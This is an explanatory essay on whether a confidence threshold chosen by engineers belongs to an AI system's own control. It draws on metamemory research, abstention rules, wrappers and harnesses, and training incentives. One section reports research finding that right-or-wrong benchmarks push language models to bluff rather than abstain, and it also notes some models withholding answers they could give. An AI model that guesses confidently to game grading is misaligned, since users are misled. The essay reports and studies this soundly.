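# Is a Confidence Threshold Set by Its Designers a System's Own Control?

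## What is a confidence threshold, and what is in dispute?

A confidence threshold is a cut-off on how sure a system must be before it answers or acts. For example, a quiz system might estimate the probability that each of its answers is right, and answer only when this probability is above 0.8. For the capital of Finland, it finds "Helsinki" with a confidence of 0.97, so it answers. For the birthday of a minor poet, its best guess has a confidence of 0.3, so it replies that it does not know. Many AI systems work like this, and people sometimes do too, as when a careful student leaves some questions blank in an exam that deducts marks for mistakes. The dispute is over whether the system controls its own answering or its designers control it through the number they chose.

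IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was a real system of this type. On the show, players press a buzzer for the right to answer a clue. They gain the clue's dollar value for a correct answer and lose it for a wrong one. Watson pressed the buzzer when its confidence in its best answer exceeded an adjustable threshold, by default 50 percent (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*).

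### Monitoring and control

The usual terms for what such a system does come from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level holds a working model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Control is the flow back down, which changes what the object level is doing and so starts, continues or stops an action. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

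In the quiz system, searching for an answer happens at the object level, arriving at a confidence of 0.97 or 0.3 is monitoring, and withholding the poet's birthday is control. Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A quiz system that printed every guess with its confidence would be like this, leaving control to the reader. Control without monitoring is also possible, but it would be blind, because sending instructions to the object level brings no information back.

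Their account of human recall includes the same step as the quiz system. A person who retrieves a plausible answer presumably checks it against a confidence threshold before saying it aloud. That threshold may move with the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one, which experiments with payoffs can test. It may also drop during a single attempt, so that a person who fails to find anything better offers an answer that seemed too doubtful a minute earlier.

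Some of Nelson and Narens's evidence suggests that the threshold can shift while memory stays the same. In recall tests, marijuana makes people give more wrong answers but doesn't change their rate of correct recall. High altitude on Mount Everest led to fewer wrong answers, also with no change in correct recall. Nelson and Narens interpret the marijuana result as a change in the threshold for speaking. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a lower threshold should also produce a few more right answers, unless nearly all the answers people were withholding were wrong.

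### The best threshold for given payoffs

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. Let *p* be the system's confidence, and suppose for now that the confidence is accurate, so that answers given at 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering pays when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

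*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a mistake loses as many points as a right answer gains (*L* = 1), the best threshold is 0.50, which is Watson's default. If a mistake loses four times as many, the best threshold is 0.80, which is the quiz system's setting, and if it loses ten times as many, the best threshold is 0.91. The formula does not include how much the system knows, so an ignorant system and a knowledgeable one should use the same threshold under the same payoffs, though the ignorant one will abstain more often.

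When *L* is zero the threshold is zero as well, and guessing always pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is the situation of most language models, the systems behind chatbots. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that developers tune to do well on such tests has every reason to bluff. Their remedy runs the formula backwards: choose a threshold *t*, then set the penalty for a mistake at *t*/(1 − *t*) and state both in the instructions. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

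Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for pattern recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the system accepts the most probable class if its probability is high enough and otherwise rejects the input. The cut-off depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. In the usual modern statement, the penalty is 1 for an error, *c* for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, and the system should answer when its confidence is above 1 − *c*.

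This is the quiz formula on another scale. Measured from the best outcome, abstaining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1 + *L*, so *c* is 1/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 4 gives *c* = 0.2 and a confidence threshold of 1 − *c* = 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the system need not know its exact confidence, only which side of 0.8 it is on, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Chow's rule is still the point of reference. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), which deals with systems that pass hard cases to an expert, includes a proof that its new rule is equivalent to Chow's.

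The rule depends on accurate confidence. If a system is right only 60 percent of the time when it reports 0.8, then answering at that level with *L* = 4 loses one point per question on average. Nelson and Narens report such overconfidence as the usual finding in people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows it for the language model GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions.

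The points must also be what the player cares about, but in *Jeopardy!* they are only a means of winning. A player who enters the final round with more than double every rival's score cannot lose. So on the last clue before that round, a player with just under half the leader's score may have to buzz at almost any confidence, because staying silent guarantees defeat, while a player with just over half may do best never to buzz. For such endgames, Watson's engineers had it simulate the rest of the game many times and compute a new threshold.

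### Four versions of the quiz system

Comparing four versions of the quiz system makes it easier to address whose control the threshold is. All four are built on the same language model and have the same payoffs (1, −4 and 0), so the best threshold is always 0.8.

- A: an engineer types 0.8 into a wrapper, the ordinary code around the model. The model produces an answer and a confidence. The wrapper compares the confidence with 0.8 and prints either the answer or "I don't know". The number 0.8 never reaches the model.
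- B: the threshold is in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each question. The prompt contains an instruction to answer only if more than 0.8 confident, because a mistake costs 4 points, and the model has to apply it.
- C: nobody writes a cut-off anywhere. During training the model gains 1 point for each right answer, loses 4 for each wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. It ends up abstaining where its chance of being right is below about 0.8.
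- D: the system starts at 0.8 and resets the number in use, for instance after a run of mistakes or when the penalty changes.

Version A is routine engineering, and version B is close to what Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether training produces anything as neat as version C. Watson is close to version D because its threshold changed during play, but its engineers wrote both the procedure that changed it and the procedure's goal. In practice games, the goal was to maximize the probability of winning. For the televised match, the engineers changed it to maximizing the probability of finishing first plus half the probability of finishing second.

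The engineering literature classifies such systems by how the part that rejects relates to the part that predicts. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call a rejector "dependent" if it uses the predictor's output, as the wrapper in version A does. They call it "integrated" if rejection is one of the possible outputs of a single model, as in version C. They also describe a "separated" rejector, which screens inputs before the predictor sees them. It can reject a question unlike anything in the training data, but it has no access to how the answering is going, so in Nelson and Narens's terms it does not monitor the answering.

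If all four versions work as intended, they answer and abstain on the same questions, so nobody could tell from a transcript of the quiz which version was used. They can behave differently when conditions change. For example, if the organisers raise the penalty from 4 points to 10, the best threshold moves to 0.91. Answering a question on which the model's confidence is 0.85 then loses about two thirds of a point on average, where it used to gain a quarter of a point. Version A goes on answering such questions until an engineer edits the wrapper. Version B stops once somebody rewrites the instruction, provided the model follows it. Version C needs new training. Version D may adjust without help, if information about the new penalty reaches it in some form. Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold on related grounds, because one model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas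 with an unstated threshold no single model is best in general unless it is always right.

### Why the ownership of the control is in doubt

An estimate of confidence is easy to produce. A spam filter computes a probability that a message is junk, and a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. Steyvers and Peters describe how researchers estimate a model's confidence directly from such probabilities, without using any statements it generates about itself. If producing these probabilities were enough for self-awareness, much ordinary software would be self-aware.

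Some researchers therefore also require that the estimate guide behaviour. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether language models can use knowledge of their internal states strategically, rather than relying on what they report about themselves. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A post on the same line of work, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, explains why such reports are suspect: developers train these models to produce plausible text, so their remarks about their own uncertainty may be plausible without being accurate. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming applied a similar standard to Watson in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, where he suggested that some computers may embody a form of metacognition. He was impressed that Watson generated a confidence rating and then used it to decide whether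 to buzz.

Version A meets this standard with one line of code. Its confidence guides its behaviour because an engineer wrote a rule that makes it do so. The requirement was meant to exclude trivial estimates, but a trivial estimate meets it once a trivial rule is attached. One can reply that the system *itself* must use the estimate, which is probably what most people who set the requirement have in mind. But that reply needs an explanation of what it takes for the system itself to use an estimate.

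The same difficulty arises in an older dispute about animals and infants. *Metacognition*, an encyclopedia article (Proust 2025), describes two camps. For the philosopher Peter Carruthers and others, uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the creature makes a judgment about its own uncertainty. Their opponents also count feelings of uncertainty that regulate behaviour without such a judgment. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel raised the worry that, on this second view, keeping one's balance would count too, since it also involves unconscious prediction and correction. Defenders answer that metacognition assesses the quality of information in activities like remembering, and that it involves conscious feeling. A quiz system easily meets the first condition, but no choice of threshold could make it meet the second.

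Another question is how much control a system exercises by abstaining. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) finds plenty of AI research on detecting errors but very little on control, by which he means a system regulating its own resources, such as deciding whether to keep working on a problem. Withholding an answer the system has already produced is modest by comparison.

### Value, comparison and purpose

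Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who set the threshold, which part of the system compares its confidence with the threshold, and whose purposes the threshold serves.

The four versions differ in how the threshold gets its value. In A, an engineer set it. In B, whoever wrote the prompt set it, perhaps a customer the engineers never met. In C, the engineers set the penalties and training produced the threshold, so it has a cause even though nobody wrote it down. In D, the system's own procedure produces the current value, though somebody wrote the procedure. If altitude did raise the thresholds of the climbers on Everest, nobody chose the new values, including the climbers themselves.

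The wrapper makes the comparison in version A, and the model makes it in versions B and C. In C it may be impossible to point to a separate comparison step, since Hendrickx and colleagues note that the effects of predicting and rejecting are indistinguishable inside an integrated model. In version D, the wrapper or the model could make the comparison, depending on which does the resetting. In version A, the system makes the comparison only if the wrapper counts as part of the system. Versions A and B may also differ in what the model does before the comparison. Steyvers and Peters think that language models may not form a second assessment of their own answers unless prompted to, and the instruction in version B is such a prompt.

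The purpose of a threshold is easy to overlook because it enters the formula only through the penalty, *L*. A penalty of 10 stands for harm to somebody, such as a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues remark that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the users. All four versions of the quiz system use a threshold that suits the people who want the system to win. Going from A to D changes who or what sets the threshold and may change where the comparison happens, but it doesn't change whose purpose the threshold serves.

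The exam candidate shows why purposes should be considered separately from the rest. Some national exams, including the Indian JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, with the deduction stated in the instructions. The examiners set the payoffs, and therefore the best threshold. The candidate judges how sure she is and compares that with the threshold. Version B is in the same position in both respects, but the candidate's marks are her own and she wants them. Someone who holds that the blank on her paper is her own doing, but that version B's "I don't know" is not the model's, has to base the difference on her stake in the marks or on what happens inside the model when it follows the instruction.

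## Can a threshold fixed by engineers belong to the system?

Of the four versions of the quiz system, A looks the least like a system in charge of its own answering, because an engineer chose the threshold and code outside the model applies it. But the threshold and the model's confidence depend on each other. The engineer doesn't know how likely the model is to be right about a particular poet's birthday, and the model's confidence has no effect until the wrapper compares it with the threshold.

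### How engineers choose the cut-off

The wrapper first has to obtain a confidence. One method is to combine the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses the average of their logarithms. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the average is about −0.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85 per token. Cacioli calls this a measure of fluency that nevertheless rises with accuracy. The other method is to ask the model for a number. The replies tend to bunch, which leaves a wrapper few useful places to put a cut-off. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai that more than 78 percent of replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values.

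A cut-off helps only if the model's confidence is usually higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 90 percent confidence on every question and is right 90 percent of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average, but a wrapper can only accept all of its answers or none. Another model reports 95 percent when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong, so any cut-off between the two removes every mistake. In signal detection theory, the mathematics psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, sensitivity is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is where the cut-off lies. In version A, the model supplies the sensitivity and the engineer supplies the criterion.

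Real models fall between Cacioli's imaginary ones. Cacioli tested four small open models on trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 76 percent of the time for Gemma 2 and 85 percent of the time for the base version of Llama 3. Yet Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four and the Llama base model the least, so a more accurate model does not always give a wrapper confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

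To choose the criterion, engineers run the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in training. Suppose the quiz engineers use 1,000 of them, with the usual payoffs of 1, −4 and 0, and get these (invented) results:

| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Points from answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 300 | 282 | 210 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 170 | 50 |
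| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 140 | −100 |
| Below 0.80 | 300 | 120 | −600 |

A cut-off of 0.80 scores 160 points and a cut-off of 0.90 scores 260, so the engineers set it at 0.90. The formula for the best threshold still holds, since answers just above the new cut-off are right 85 percent of the time and answers just below it only 70 percent. But the 0.90 in the wrapper now includes a correction for the model's overconfidence, which the engineers discovered by marking its answers. They could equally keep 0.80 and add a step that turns a reported 0.85 into 0.70. Either way, part of judging how reliable the answers are now happens in the wrapper instead of the model.

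The marking must also be accurate. Cacioli's first automatic marker rejected many correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, and Cacioli had to withdraw a main result after the error was found. Engineers who relied on such marks would set the threshold too high, especially for the wordier model, which would then decline to answer questions it could answer correctly.

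If the engineers delete the wrapper, the system answers all 1,000 questions and loses 440 points. The model is unchanged and gives the same answers with the same confidences, including a birthday for the minor poet at 0.3, but nothing compares those confidences with a threshold.

### A wrapper that makes the model try again

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a more elaborate wrapper around Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from the company Anthropic. They call it a metacognitive harness and base it on Nelson and Narens's two levels. The quiz wrapper withholds doubtful answers, whereas the harness makes the model try again. It therefore regulates effort, the kind of control that Shakarian found so little of in AI research. For each problem it works as follows:

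1. The harness asks the model for a "feeling of knowing", a score from 0 to 1 for whether it feels it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem. In the same reply it scores its confidence in the answer, which Cao and colleagues call a "judgment of learning", and gives a reason for the score.
3. A decision rule outside the model takes the two scores and either accepts the answer or orders another attempt.
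4. Before a new attempt, the model receives its earlier answers, scores and reasons, but not its earlier working. The prompt tells it to try a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one of the answers without seeing the scores.

The decision rule in step 3 corresponds to the 0.90 in the quiz wrapper. Cao and colleagues used data to learn how each model's scores relate to right answers, rather than setting a cut-off on the raw scores, because a score of 0.8 may mean different things from different models. They ran each of nine models on 100 problems that were not in their benchmarks and recorded the two scores and whether the answer was right. Then they fitted a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points. Each point here is a pair of scores, and the boundary separates the pairs that tend to go with right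 answers from those that tend to go with wrong ones. They tried 134 variants for each model and kept the best, which was a cubic curve for Sonnet 4.6 and a straight line for two other Anthropic models. A further step turns a point's position relative to the boundary into a probability of being right. In the set-up they describe for their detailed tests, the harness stops when this probability reaches 0.7, a value that, unlike the boundary, was set by hand.

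Fitting changes some models' scores a great deal. The two raw scores of Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from its real accuracy by 0.47 and 0.53 on average, but its fitted probability differed by only 0.15. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose scores passed all of the researchers' checks before and after fitting. They chose it for the main experiments for that reason, so the gains may be smaller for other models.

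Sonnet 4.6 got 48.3 percent of 1,859 benchmark problems right in a single attempt, and 56.9 percent with the harness. The gain was 12 points on expert-level science questions, 10 on programming and 5 on problems with images. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 74.6 percent on the hardest programming problems but fell slightly on the easy ones. The average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model settle on a final answer cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7 percent.

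These gains come from the extra attempts, the notes on earlier attempts and the final judge as well as from the decision rule. There is less evidence that the rule itself helps. On a sample of 100 problems, the full harness got 47 percent right, while a version that retried at random with the same average number of attempts got 45.7 percent. The 95 percent interval around the 47 runs from 37 to 57, so this test cannot distinguish the two. The breakdown by first score is more encouraging. Accuracy rose from 16 to 42 percent on problems where the model's first score was low, and dipped from 67 to 64 percent where it was high. The scores seem to identify problems worth another attempt, although those problems also had more room for improvement.

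The paper's title makes two claims. The first, that models have useful confidence signals, has good support, since accuracy generally rose with the scores in most of the nine models. For the second, that models do not act on these signals, Cao and colleagues compared how long the models reasoned at low, medium and high confidence, and found no consistent pattern. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, while several open-weight models did the opposite. The Anthropic pattern could be a modest form of control, or it may only mean that easy problems take fewer steps. The score given after answering could not have guided the reasoning before it, and reasoning length is only one of the things a model might adjust. A more cautious claim is that these models did not reliably put more effort into the problems they were less sure of, and that Sonnet 4.6 did so once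 the harness acted on its scores.

### Where the system ends

Cao and colleagues added the harness without changing Sonnet 4.6's parameters. The harness controls the model from outside, but if "the system" means the model and harness together, the system controls itself. The same is true of version A.

Researchers who build such systems often prefer the larger unit. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) define metacognition in generative AI as a system's use of information about its own states and outputs to manage what it generates next. They do not require consciousness, and they allow verifiers, memory stores and harnesses to perform part of this process. They too count a confidence score as metacognitive only if it is available for later evaluation or control, so version A qualifies.

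They also extend the analysis to the workflows, users and institutions around a model, which makes it harder to say what belongs to the system. In the quiz system that prints every guess with its confidence and leaves the choice to the reader, the model, printout and reader together monitor and control the answering at least as well as version A does. If a part belongs to the system whenever it turns the system's confidence into action, then every system with a human supervisor controls itself, and calling this self-control is no longer informative. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, tie the capacity for agency to hierarchical structure inside a system. That would give a wrapper a stronger claim than a reader to be part of the system's own control, provided that the wrapper is inside the system. Organisms, their main subject, usually have a skin or membrane that marks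 what is inside, but software has no boundary as obvious.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can extend beyond the skin. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the street and goes there. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is on that street even before he looks. Their conditions include that the notebook is reliably there when he needs it, that he can consult it easily and that he trusts what it contains.

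If a pilot's pre-flight checklist sets a minimum oil pressure, and she stays on the ground because the gauge reads below it, most people would say that she decided to stay. The manufacturer set the cut-off, but she read the gauge and made the comparison. The 0.90 in the wrapper might play the same role for the quiz system as the checklist does for the pilot.

The analogy is weak because the pilot uses the list, while the model in version A does not use the wrapper. She reads each item and might notice that one of them makes no sense today, but the number 0.90 never reaches the model. A closer comparison is a clerk who drafts replies to letters and marks how sure he is of each one. His supervisor posts the drafts marked 90 or above and puts the others aside. The office controls what it sends out, but it would be odd to credit the clerk with that control. Clark and Chalmers's conditions support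 the same conclusion, because the model has no access to the wrapper and so has no occasion to trust it. In the metacognitive harness, the model reads a record of earlier answers, scores and reasons before a new attempt. That record resembles Otto's notebook, but the rule that orders the attempt does not.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to Clark and Chalmers that a causal connection to a mind does not make something part of that mind. The notebook affects Otto's thinking, as a pencil affects a calculation, but they would say that the thinking still happens in Otto. If they are right, a model plus a wrapper is a device that contains a language model, and there is no reason to treat the pair as a single thinker. Someone who prefers the larger unit can accept this. A heating system includes its thermostat and controls the temperature of a house, and nobody supposes that it thinks.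 (Fred Dretske's complaint that a thermostat owes its workings to its designers and not to its own learning is an objection to calling the control its own, not to counting the thermostat as part of the heating system.)

Calling the larger unit "the system" is a good answer if the question is what declined to give the poet's birthday. The quiz product did, and a customer who relies on it need not care which component was responsible. But many people who ask whether an AI controls its own answering want to know about the model, and pointing to the larger unit doesn't answer their question. The product's abstentions aren't evidence that the model regulates itself, because the same model answers everything without the wrapper.

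### Designing a thing and controlling it

Someone could still object that the engineers, not the larger unit, control the answering. The best reply is in *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book about free will. Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. By this definition, a child with a transmitter controls a model aeroplane, but the company that designed it does not, although the company determined how the aeroplane responds to every signal.

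Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, argues for a related distinction between causation and control. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell but cannot steer it after firing. A drone pilot on the ground can steer because she continually receives information about the effect of each joystick movement. Without that feedback, she would be in the gunner's position.

Spacecraft often put their makers in that position too. When the Viking landers descended to Mars in 1976, radio signals took about 20 minutes each way, so the on-board computers had to navigate from separation to touchdown. The orbiters kept working for longer than planned, while delays in controlling them from Earth increased. *The Autonomous Viking* (Hutchings, 1983) describes how the ground crew gradually made them autonomous over two years. In May 1999, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory handed its Deep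 Space 1 probe to a program called Remote Agent for 35 hours. According to MIT Technology Review, Remote Agent needed only high-level commands, such as an instruction to photograph an asteroid, and worked out the steps itself.

Even an engineer who wrote every line of a craft's program may be unable to influence what it does next while it is out of timely contact. On Dennett's account, the on-board program is then in control. Dennett was also working with the philosopher Keith Frankish on a thought experiment that starts with a remote-controlled drone and moves the pilot's controls on board step by step, until the drone is the only agent controlling it.

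The quiz wrapper fits this account fairly well. When the question about the poet arrives, the engineer does not know that the model's confidence is 0.3, but the wrapper receives that number and acts on it. Unlike Viking's ground crew, the engineer can change the threshold from 0.90 to zero at any moment, so she controls the policy. She would control the individual answers only if she watched the confidences as they came in and could intervene before the wrapper acted.

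One objection is that a spacecraft only carries out its makers' earlier choices. On this view, if they decided beforehand that it would switch off a camera when a battery ran low, they are really the ones who switched it off. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, describes the intuition behind this objection, that anything following a pre-conceived internal plan is a mere puppet. She contrasts it with the intuition that a thing loses autonomy when the external environment determines what it does. She thinks the two can be reconciled. At least one has to be qualified, because behaviour that came from neither a plan nor the environment would be hard to tell from chance.

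Dennett would probably answer that the makers chose a policy, and that the craft's particular actions depend on conditions they did not know about. His discussion of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, supports this reading. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) remarks that Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, would never have dared to consider a calm move that Deep Blue made under heavy pressure. If so, Hsu did not choose the move in advance for the machine to carry out. Dennett could add that evolution and upbringing shaped human dispositions, so people would not control anything either if control always belonged to whatever shaped a thing's dispositions. Engineers, unlike evolution, want something from what they make. This difference affects whose purposes the craft serves, but it gives nobody on Earth the power to steer it.

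The comparison with Deep Blue gives less reason to credit the quiz wrapper with its own control than to credit a spacecraft with it. Nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's move without a search something like its own, whereas anyone who knows the confidence and the cut-off can predict what the wrapper will do. The engineer cannot foresee the confidence, but that comes from the model, which does none of the controlling in version A. The curve in the metacognitive harness is harder to apply by eye, but once the researchers have fitted it, it is as fixed as the cut-off.

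Dennett's account also assumes it is clear what counts as on board. Viking's computers were bolted to the craft, but one company may wrap a rented language model in its own code, while another wraps the same model differently or not at all. His argument gives good grounds for saying that the wrapped product, and not its engineer, controls each answer, but it does not show that the wrapper is part of the model.

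Dennett also does not think that all self-control is equal. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, he grants that Deep Blue monitors its own search to some extent, but treats this as an innate policy of its design, outside its flexible control. Deep Blue could not examine the settings that governed its search and decide that they were poor. The 0.90 in the wrapper is the same kind of setting. If it is too high, the quiz system will keep withholding good answers until an engineer notices.

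## Do language models acquire thresholds in training?

Version C of the quiz system has no explicit threshold, such as 0.90, for an engineer to correct. If it abstains when it is unsure, it learned to do so in training, and the engineers can find its threshold only by observing what it does.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to give the kind of replies they want. Pretraining gives the model probabilities, but probably not a cut-off on them. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that a model pretrained on error-free text will still make facts up. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language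 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reach the same result for text that contains plenty of statements like "I don't know". A writer who says he doesn't know when a poet was born is reporting a gap in his own knowledge, which has little to do with the gaps in the model's. To acquire a cut-off on its own confidence, a model needs training that responds to its own answers.

### How training can install a cut-off

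A language model can acquire a threshold by training on examples. Suppose the quiz engineers ask the pretrained model 1,000 questions and mark its answers. They then train it to reproduce a target reply for each question, which is its own answer if that was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. Among questions the model has a 60 percent chance of getting right, six in ten targets are answers and four in ten are "I don't know". If the model learns these proportions and then gives its most probable reply, it answers these questions and abstains on those where its chance is 40 percent. The cut-off is therefore 0.5, which isn't written anywhere in the procedure but follows from the rule for writing targets. To get 0.8, the engineers could ask each question ten times and keep the answer as the target only if the model was right at least eight times.

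Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of targets. The model produces several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. Under the quiz payoffs, answers about the poet's birthday, where the model's confidence is 0.3, score 0.3 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.5 on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, becomes more probable. When the model's confidence is 0.85, answers score 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, so answering becomes more probable. The average score is zero at a confidence of 0.8, which is the best threshold under the payoff formula.

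The engineer who chose the penalty of 4 in effect chose the threshold of 0.8, though nobody wrote that number down, because each penalty has exactly one best threshold. She could have rewarded abstention instead of penalising mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the two schemes are equivalent. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0.8 and a mistake scores 0. Subtracting 0.8 from each score and dividing by 0.2 gives the quiz payoffs of 1, 0 and −4.

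However, training may not reach the best threshold. Under the quiz payoffs, answering at confidence *p* scores 5*p* − 4 on average. Answering at 0.3 loses 2.5 points, but answering at 0.78 loses only 0.1, so training has little effect on borderline questions. The model will probably shift gradually from abstaining to answering around 0.8. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only replies that the model sometimes produces, so it cannot reward abstention in a model that never abstains.

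Mistakes by the grader can do more damage. If it marked 26 percent of correct answers wrong, as Cacioli's first automatic marker did with one model, a right answer would score 0.74 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.3 on average. The model would then do best to abstain on every question, even those it could answer correctly.

The model may not have learned a cut-off on its confidence at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe two methods of fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. Tjandra and colleagues train models to abstain using semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Chuang and colleagues, in a method called Self-REF, train a model to produce special tokens that express its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues object that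 such methods leave open what the model has learned. If engineers train a model to say "I don't know" to many questions about minor poets, it may learn to abstain when it is unsure, or it may instead learn to abstain whenever the question is about a minor poet. Only the first is a confidence threshold. To tell which it learned, engineers need to ask it a question about a minor poet whose answer it knows.

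### What developers reward in practice

Most widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives some credit, and its ten-point scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented material.

Such tests can affect a model's threshold even if developers never train on them directly. Developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and to decide which version to release. If two versions know the same amount but one guesses more, the one that guesses more gets higher accuracy, and developers are likely to keep it. By selecting for accuracy, developers can therefore release a model with a low threshold without intending to.

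Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the researchers stated the scoring with each question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so it had evidently been withholding some right answers.

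They also ran four larger models on SimpleQA without saying how they would score the replies. They report each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted per mistake, from which one can work out (to within a point or two) how often each model was wrong and how often it abstained:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
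| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Three of the models behaved almost as if mistakes carried no penalty, which is what right-or-wrong grading rewards. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, declined to answer 33 percent of the questions. When it was told to always make a best guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent, so it could answer roughly a quarter of the declined questions correctly, compared with 55 percent of those it had chosen to answer. It abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong, as we would expect from a confidence threshold, although we cannot tell from these averages where the threshold was.

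Grok 4 seldom abstained by default, but its confidence was of some use. When the instructions set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, its score under that scheme rose from 0.02 to 0.22 per question, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold went up, but not often enough. Under penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four of the answers given were right, whereas the best policy would have been to answer only when confidence was above 0.75.

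How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented names of microbes, with a prompt that explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models classified from 0.5 to 92 percent of the invented species. GPT-5 rejected 97.5 percent of them, though it declined only about 7 percent of SimpleQA questions. The test cannot locate a threshold, because every classification of an invented species was wrong. But it does suggest that how often a model abstains on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often it will abstain when the prompt explicitly allows it.

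### Finding a threshold that nobody stated

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a four-phase experiment to find out whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with one right option and three wrong ones. They analysed OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The prompts asked the models to answer with a single digit, without writing out any reasoning first.

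In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7 percent right. The researchers measured confidence by the probability that a model gave to the option it chose. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they divided each model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, using a separate set of 1,000 questions to find the constant. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was very overconfident. In a separate step, they also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models had no option to abstain until after both measurements, so the choice to abstain could not have influenced them.

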